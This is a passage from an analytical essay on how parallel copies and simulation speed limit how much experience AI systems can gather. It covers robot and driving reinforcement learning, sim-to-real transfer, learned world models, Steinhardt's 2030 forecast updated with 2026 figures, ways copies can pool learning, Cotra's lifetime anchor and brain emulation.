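| Throw an object into a bucket | 16.8 | 19.2 | 23.7 |
| Turn an object to a given position | 2.9 | 23.2 | 38.6 |
| The same with two arms | 1.7 | 14.5 | 28.6 |

On three of the four tasks, population-based training recovers much of the performance that PPO loses, even without combining the policies' data. Combining that data helps most on the two turning tasks. Performance fell when Singla and colleagues let every policy learn from all the others, probably because the policies became too similar.

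SAPG learns more from each update, but the experiments do not show how much time it saves. Singla and colleagues compared the methods by number of steps because the runs used different machines. Each run took 48 to 60 hours on one GPU and made about 51,000 updates, estimated from the batch size. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SAPG as state of the art.

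Another remedy is to learn more than once from the same experience. PPO discards its data after each round of updates. Seo and colleagues instead used FastSAC and FastTD3, which store old steps and keep learning from them. This saves time when the simulator is the bottleneck, as it often was on uneven ground. Both methods learned humanoid walking much faster than PPO in wall-clock time. Reuse does not suit every method, though. For OpenAI Five, which used PPO, reusing each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning.

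GigaFlow instead discards up to 80% of steps and trains on those that turned out clearly better or worse than expected. Most driving is routine, and the critic predicts its outcome accurately, so routine steps barely change the policy. Many skills still took 100 billion to a trillion steps to master.

### What simulators leave out

Contact between objects takes a lot of computation to simulate and is hard to get right. ANYmal's simulator needed four physics steps for every decision the policy made, and it spent much of its time detecting and handling contacts. Rudin and colleagues simplified the robot's body to the parts most likely to touch the ground. Even so, in the first minutes of training, when robots stood close together and often fell, simulation took twice as long as it did at the end.

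The Rubik's cube project did not try to model the cube exactly. It varied friction, sizes and other properties at random, so that the policy would learn to cope with whatever the real cube turned out to be like. Its main method, automatic domain randomization, starts with a single environment and widens the range of variation as the policy improves. The researchers tested several policies on a simpler task, turning a block in the hand, with a maximum of 50 successes in a row:

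| Training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Randomization set by hand, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic randomization, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic randomization, longest run at larger scale | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two 14-day policies performed about equally well in simulation, but one did five times as well on the real hand. Success in simulation is therefore a poor guide to success in reality, and real tests cannot run faster than real time. The researchers could run only ten real trials per policy, compared with 500 simulated ones. On the Rubik's cube itself, the best policy completed a scramble of 26 rotations in two of ten attempts when it used sensors inside the cube, and in none when it used only cameras.

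Vision can fail even more badly. A camera model trained without randomized images misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. Training with randomized images changed the errors to 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees in reality.

Policies trained in simulation transfer better to newer walking robots. ANYmal climbed real stairs, although errors in its terrain map forced Rudin and colleagues to limit its speed to 0.6 metres per second. A humanoid trained with Seo and colleagues' method danced for more than two minutes. Seo and colleagues describe development as a loop in which engineers train a policy, try it on the robot, correct the simulator and train again. Cutting training from hours to 15 minutes allows more rounds a day, but each round still includes a test at real-world speed.

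Many fast simulators also save time by not rendering images. OpenAI Five received lists of numbers about the game, because rendering every frame would have required many times more computation. GigaFlow likewise gives drivers the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. *Pictura* (2026) describes a compromise, which is to draw roads and vehicles as simple shapes from the driver's viewpoint on the same chip that runs the policy. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains policies on images from a fast simulator. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues expect realistic images to make each hour of experience much more expensive, but they think adding machines could keep the training time the same.

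People are harder to simulate than cars. In self-play, the method behind GigaFlow, copies of the policy control the other road users. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic therefore becomes more capable as the policy improves, which automatically makes the practice harder. But the copies may settle on habits that no human driver shares. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and its method rewards simulated drivers for behaving like a model of human driving. GigaFlow reduces the problem by randomly varying drivers' priorities, so some are cautious and a few even drive against traffic. However, *SHRED* (2026) points out that GigaFlow's pedestrians and cyclists move by the same equations as its cars.

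The slow speed of each copy matters most when consequences take a long time to appear. In the systems above, an ANYmal episode lasts at most 20 seconds, a Capture the Flag game five minutes and a Dota game about 45 minutes. Berner and colleagues found that OpenAI Five improved as it took account of rewards further ahead, up to the longest horizons they tried (6 to 12 minutes). At GigaFlow's 0.14 times real speed, a choice whose result appears after a simulated year would take seven years to evaluate.

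Running fewer copies may not make each one much faster. Below about 4,000 ANYmal robots on a GPU, reducing the number of robots barely shortens each simulation step. The methods for simulating many moments at once, described in the previous section, might help with smooth motion but would work poorly with sudden contacts. For longer tasks, the simulator would also need accurate rules for everything that affects the outcome, which come with a game like Dota but not with a company or a living cell.

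### Simulators that learn from recordings

A learned world model replaces hand-written rules with a neural network that predicts what will happen next. For example, it might take recent images of a street and an action, then generate the next images. Developers can train it on recordings instead of writing equations for rain or the movements of a crowd. GM World, General Motors' version, generates traffic scenes from written descriptions and boxes that mark where objects should go. Snyder reports that it has produced snowy streets without training on images of snow, and that it can edit an existing scene to add a car cutting in.

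The speed of such a model is limited because each new image usually depends on the one before. If the world runs at 20 images per simulated second and the network takes 50 milliseconds to generate each one, one copy runs exactly at real time. Matching GigaFlow's experience rate would then take 360,000 copies, each running a network probably far larger than GigaFlow's policy.

Errors also carry over from one image to the next. If each step adds an error δ and multiplies the existing error by g, the total after T steps is

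δ × (gᵀ − 1)/(g − 1).

With δ = 0.001 and g = 1.1, the error exceeds 1 after 50 steps, which is 2.5 seconds at 20 images per second. If 1 means completely wrong, the simulation is useless by then. With g = 0.8, the error never exceeds 0.005. A learned simulator may therefore stay accurate for a long time on an empty road but go wrong quickly in a dense crowd, where small differences grow.

Training can make these errors worse, because a policy trained to seek high rewards may learn actions that the model wrongly predicts will succeed. Starting many short simulations from recorded moments limits how much errors build up, but it also misses any consequence that would appear only after the simulation ends. Snyder does not say how fast GM World runs or how long its scenes remain accurate.

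General Motors combines detailed simulations with fast, simple ones. A policy first trains in Boxworld, a simple simulation, then teaches the model that will drive the car. The company runs the same scene in both forms at once, so the student receives realistic sensor data while the teacher guides its actions using the simple version. According to Snyder, 30 minutes of this teaching can capture the equivalent of 12 hours of reinforcement learning.

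## Estimates of how many years of learning fit into a day

Forecasters have also multiplied the speed of one copy by the number of copies to estimate what language models could do. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt (2023) predicted that the copies of a large model in 2030 could together gather 2,500 years of learning in a day.

### A forecast for 2030

Steinhardt assumed that humans think at 380 words a minute, which is about 500 tokens a minute, or 8.3 a second. GPT-4 wrote 370 words a minute in April 2023, roughly matching human speed. For 2030, Steinhardt predicted five times human speed, since going faster would bring little practical benefit, and gave a 50% chance that the true figure would be between half and 20 times human speed.

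Developers can also trade throughput for speed by splitting each matrix multiplication across more chips. Steinhardt's rule is that each copy can run k² times as fast if total throughput falls by a factor of k. With k = 5, a copy goes from 5 to 125 times human speed, and each token costs five times as much.

The amount of work comes from comparing the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and generating one token takes about 2N. The compute for one training run could therefore generate

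6ND / 2N = 3D

tokens, whatever the model's size. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so the same compute could generate 900 billion, or about 3,400 years of thought at 500 tokens a minute.

Steinhardt expected a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP by 2030, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. By the Chinchilla rule, training data grows as the square root of compute, so it would grow about 180-fold. GPT-3 was also about four times too large for its compute, which adds another factor of four. The result is about 2.5 million years of work. Steinhardt lowered this to 1.8 million because text might run short, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. The stated correction, to 100-fold data growth, would give 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with the range. If 1.8 million copies each work at five times human speed, they do 1.8 million years of work in a fifth of a year, or 2.4 months.

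For learning, the forecast counts copies at human speed. If the training run lasted at most 1.2 years, its chips could run at least 1.5 million of them. A second estimate, based on 250 million people a day each requesting a few minutes' worth of text, gives about a million. A million copies that each learn for one day gather

1,000,000 days / 365 ≈ 2,700 years

of experience, which Steinhardt rounds down to 2,500.

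The figures for work and learning assume different amounts of hardware. To do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, the developer needs enough chips to repeat the whole training run in 2.4 months. If the run took 1.2 years, the work would also take 1.2 years on the same chips. Steinhardt also writes that 360,000 copies running at 125 times human speed could each do a year's work in three days. By the k² rule, however, the chips that run 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed can run only 14,400 at 125 times. Running 360,000 would take 25 times as many chips.

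### The same quantities in 2026

Speeds have risen faster than the forecast. Five times human speed is 42 tokens per second, and 125 times is about 1,040. NVIDIA estimates that popular agent tools already run at 60 tokens per second. GPT-5.6 Sol reaches up to 750 on Cerebras hardware, or 90 times human speed, and Kimi K2.6 reaches 981, or 118 times.

The comparison with people is shaky, though, because the figure of 380 words a minute counts the fragments in which people think. The same thoughts written out as full sentences would come to about 4,200 words a minute. By that measure, 60 tokens per second is slower than a person thinks, and 981 is only about ten times as fast. METR avoided this conversion by comparing agents with people on actual tasks, and found that the agents were typically several times faster.

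The k² rule underestimates how much throughput is lost near a chip's top speed. In Erdil's calculation for DeepSeek-V3, going from 116 to 215 tokens per second cuts throughput per chip 35-fold, but the rule predicts only 1.4-fold. The rule is more accurate at moderate speeds. OpenAI charges twice as much for up to 2.5 times the speed, and the rule predicts 1.6 times the cost.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, and the same compute could generate 99 trillion, or about 380,000 years of thought. This estimate of total work is already close to the bottom of Steinhardt's range, even though the run used only about a thousandth of the compute in the forecast. The compute could generate so many tokens because V4-Pro uses few parameters for each token and trained on a lot of text. In practice, the chips would take longer to generate those tokens than the training run took, because generation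 leaves more of their arithmetic units idle.

Running a million copies at human speed would take only about 16,000 H100s. In Erdil's efficient arrangement for DeepSeek-V3, each H100 produces about 530 tokens per second, enough for 64 copies. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

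Agents with long contexts need more memory, so each chip can run fewer of them. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates capacity for this kind of work and finds that it grew much faster than raw 8-bit arithmetic, which grew 2.6-fold. The Russian technology site iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the calculation covers all chips sold up to mid-2026 and assumes that each request adds about 1,000 tokens to a stored context of 262,000. It also reports that in a check with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chip reached only about half the calculated throughput. Growth should also slow, since the GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200 on this measure, but its successor should have only 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300.

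A newer benchmark directly measures how many agents a system can serve at a required speed by replaying recorded coding sessions, including pauses for tool use. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system served up to 20 times as many DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents per megawatt as the H200.

The use of agents is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, had been doubling about every month. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX* that long sessions with agents now dominate the traffic of deployed models. But an agent that fixes a customer's program does not change the model's parameters, so even a million working copies learn nothing lasting unless someone collects their experience and trains on it.

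### A million first days

If a million copies of an AI each spend one day learning Japanese, they accumulate about 2,700 years of study in total. But by evening each copy has had only a first lesson, whereas one mind studying for 2,700 years could build each lesson on the ones before it.

Developers already train models on this scale of total experience. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) converts training text into human reading time at about three tokens per second. At that rate, V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are about 350,000 years of reading. If the run lasted 90 days, it processed 3,900 years of reading a day, well above the forecast for 2030. With an estimated 350,000 updates, each update was an average over about a year of reading.

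Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, considers a future AI that learns much as a human brain does. In the discussion of that post, Byrnes posed what he called the parallel-experiences question. He imagined making ten copies of a model like an eight-year-old's brain and giving each copy a different experience for an hour, such as reading about trucks, watching a programme about baking, or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. He asked whether one model could then have everything the ten copies learned, and be no worse than if it had done the ten things in turn.

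Byrnes expected machine-learning engineers to say yes, because they have trained models this way for years, and biologists to say no, because brains did not evolve to merge. One commenter pointed out that animals cannot split and merge, so their failure to do it is little evidence about whether a learning method could. The commenter added that gradients from single experiences are noisy and that using more experiences makes them more accurate.

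Byrnes took a middle position. Copies could probably learn about trucks and baking in parallel if they merged often enough. But people learn multiplication before exponentiation, and exponentiation before nonabelian cohomology, a branch of advanced mathematics, because the later ideas make no sense without the earlier ones. A copy that starts with a cohomology textbook gains little from it, however many other copies are studying multiplication at the same time.

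If L years of learning have to happen in strict sequence, a learner at v times human speed needs at least

T = L / v

years, however many copies run. Byrnes did not know whether parallel experience could shorten a 30-year education to 15, 5 or 2 years in sequence. The table gives the time for each case.

| Years in strict sequence | Time at 5 times human speed | Time at 125 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
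| 30 | 6 years | 88 days |
| 15 | 3 years | 44 days |
| 5 | 1 year | 15 days |
| 2 | 5 months | 6 days |

Copies can still help a great deal inside each stage. In a course of 200 topics, each of which takes 1,000 ten-minute exercises and builds on the topic before, one learner at human speed would need 3.8 years of uninterrupted practice. A thousand copies could do one exercise each, pool the results and move on to the next topic, finishing in 33 hours plus the time for 200 rounds of pooling. A million copies would be no faster, because each topic has only 1,000 exercises. This assumes that the pooled model learns as much from 1,000 simultaneous exercises as one learner does from 1,000 in a row, which depends on how the copies pool their results.

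### How copies can pool what they learn

The usual way to combine what many copies of a model learn is to average their gradients, as in data parallelism. Averaging preserves lessons that many experiences share, but a discovery by one copy in a million gets only a millionth of the weight unless the trainer picks it out and repeats it.

Steinhardt used the gradient noise scale to argue that learning in parallel would lose little efficiency. Li, Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiments with mathematics problems support this for up to 8,192 episodes per update, but not for 16,384. A million copies with one episode each would produce 122 times as many episodes as 8,192. If they all worked on a single kind of task, most of them would probably add little. More copies might be useful on a broad mixture of tasks, because gradients vary more across such a mixture.

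Depending on the method, pooled training can also damage what a model already knows. In Hoy, Fan and colleagues' 2026 tests, evolution strategies lowered a model's score on an unrelated common-sense test, while GRPO, which averages gradients, barely changed it.

Copies can also train separately for a while and then merge their weights, as in DiLoCo. In the 2025 and 2026 tests of this method on models with billions of parameters, merging up to eight copies reduced quality only slightly.

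The copies in those experiments all practised the same general task. If copies spent weeks in different professions, their weights would differ much more, and averaging them could damage skills that every copy has. Suppose part of a network multiplies two weights, and the correct product is 1. One copy has learned the weights 2 and 0.5, and another has learned 0.5 and 2. Each pair gives the correct product, but averaging them gives 1.25 and 1.25, whose product is 1.56.

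With shared notes, one copy of the model writes down what it found and the others read it, without any change to the parameters. Notes preserve exact facts, such as the cause of a bug, and a single discovery can reach every copy in full. They are less suited to skills that are hard to put into words, and a copy that no longer has the notes loses what it gained from them.

The main limit is how much text a model can take in at once. At 500 tokens a minute, a copy produces 720,000 tokens of thought in a day. A model that accepts a million tokens could fit only one token from each of a million copies. The copies could search a shared library instead, but each would benefit only from the notes it searched for.

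Rereading notes takes little compute once a machine has processed them. Quilici and colleagues published a benchmark of coding sessions with contexts of over a million tokens. In those sessions, more than 95% of the input was already in the KV cache.

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of one or more teachers. Their weights need not be compatible, so the teachers can have different designs and sizes. Suppose 1,000 specialists each learned a different skill in 12 hours, and a student then trained on the outputs of each in turn for 30 minutes. The student's training would take about three weeks, though mixing several skills in each batch could shorten it. The ratio of 12 hours to 30 minutes is the one that Snyder reported for General Motors' driving models in 2026. The student can be unreliable in situations that its training did not cover, even if the teacher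 would have handled them.

All these methods make the copies more alike, which can reduce the value of having many, as Singla and colleagues found with simulated robots.

### One human lifetime

Before Steinhardt's forecast, Cotra had considered the computation in a human upbringing as a guide to the compute that a transformative AI might need. Such a system would raise economic growth from about 3% to about 30% a year. This lifetime anchor multiplies a rough estimate of the brain's computing speed by about 32 years:

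10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra guessed that training would most likely need about 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, or 10²⁷ FLOP, with a very wide range. Models of the time learned from far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3's training text amounted to about 100 lifetimes of reading, and Cotra put OpenAI Five at 200 lifetimes of play. OpenAI reports 40,000 years of play, which would be about 1,250 lifetimes. Babies may also start with useful knowledge from evolution, such as what faces look like.

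Cotra gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in the final forecast, according to Byrnes. One reason was that companies in 2020 could afford training runs near 10²⁴ FLOP but had produced nothing transformative. Byrnes replied that the companies could not have used a brain-like learning method because nobody had discovered one. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the anchor and half of Cotra's central figure.

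The anchor is about compute and doesn't specify how long training takes. Cotra noted that models with very long effective horizons, where feedback comes only after a long wait, would need thousands of passes through the network per second to keep training from taking too long.

Byrnes estimated how long a brain-like model would take to train by comparing it with AlphaStar, whose training used about 10²³ FLOP in 14 days. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP takes 140 days, so 30 years of experience would pass at about 80 times real time. The estimate holds only if the brain-like model can use as many chips at once as AlphaStar did. AlphaStar got much of its parallelism from playing many games at the same time, while a model learning from a single upbringing would have to split its own computation across the chips.

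Communication between chips could then become the bottleneck. A 2015 comparison suggested that supercomputers could not quite simulate the brain's traffic in real time. Byrnes argued that this overstated the problem, because most connections in a brain are short. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain 13.5 millimetres wide, most signals would stay within one chip, and traffic between chips would be about 1,000 times lower than the comparison assumed.

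Byrnes also thought 30 years was too long, because the best 15-year-old programmers outperform most adults and have not spent every minute learning. Training would be slower if it required years of practice with a physical robot, but he expected books, videos and virtual worlds to replace most of that practice.

### Emulated brains

A whole brain emulation would be a software copy of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave like the original. It would start with everything that person had learned, so its speed would matter mainly for further learning and work.

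*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) surveyed the neural simulations of its time. Most ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than biology, and a few were close to real time. One simulation took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity in 22 million detailed neurons. Another, with as many neurons as a human brain, took 50 days to simulate one second.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to run close to real time, even though existing simulations were slower. Those simulations were slow more because researchers had chosen models that only just fitted their computers, and were willing to wait for results, than because of any basic limit. The computing power needed depends heavily on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a real-time model of neurons exchanging electrical pulses would need 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, equal to the peak speed of about 450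 Nvidia B200 chips. If the model also has to include the electrical state of each part of each neuron, their estimate rises to 10²² FLOP per second, or about 4.4 million chips at peak speed.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expected much higher speeds to follow. The chapter *Scales* compares nerve fibres, which carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, with circuit boards, which carry them at about half the speed of light. If signal delay were the only limit, a brain-sized emulation could run at least a million times faster than the brain. Neurons also take at least 20 milliseconds to react, about 10 billion times longer than the switching time of the fastest circuits. If a program needed 10,000 circuit cycles to compute whether a neuron fires, it would again run about a million times faster than the brain.

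Hanson assumed that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range, because the brain's work divides well among processors. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that this fails for very slow emulations because they need less computing power but just as much memory. Within the proportional range, one emulation at 1,000 times human speed costs as much as 1,000 at human speed, whereas under Steinhardt's rule tokens cost more when they are generated faster. A 30-year education would take 11 days at 1,000 times human speed and 16 minutes at a million times, if the teachers and surroundings could keep up.

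According to the chapter *Variations*, the first emulations would run at about human speed, and most later ones would run 250 to 4,000 times as fast. One limit on speed is the delay in messages sent across a city, which very fast minds would notice.

Hanson's emulations do not need to merge, because an employer trains one in sequence and then copies it as often as needed. Most copies do a short task and then end, which cuts costs by a factor of two or three but loses whatever they might have learned. The same approach would work for any AI that learns quickly enough. At 125 times human speed, one learner could finish the 30-year education in 88 days, and a million copies could start work the next day.

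The table compares the estimates.

| Estimate | Speed of one copy, relative to a person | Number of copies | Assumption that carries most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, work | 5 | 1.8 million | The developer's chips could repeat a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 2.4 months |
| Steinhardt, faster work | 125 | 14,400 on the same chips | Speed can rise 25-fold for a fivefold loss of throughput |
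| Steinhardt, learning | 1 | 1 million | Copies can pool their experience with little loss |
| Cotra, lifetime anchor | not specified | not specified | Training needs about 1,000 times the computation of a human upbringing |
| Byrnes | 80 | 1 | One brain-like model can use as many chips at once as AlphaStar's training did |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | about 1 | 1 | Computers become powerful enough for the level of detail required |
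| Hanson | 250 to 4,000 | as many as employers will pay for | Cost stays proportional to speed |
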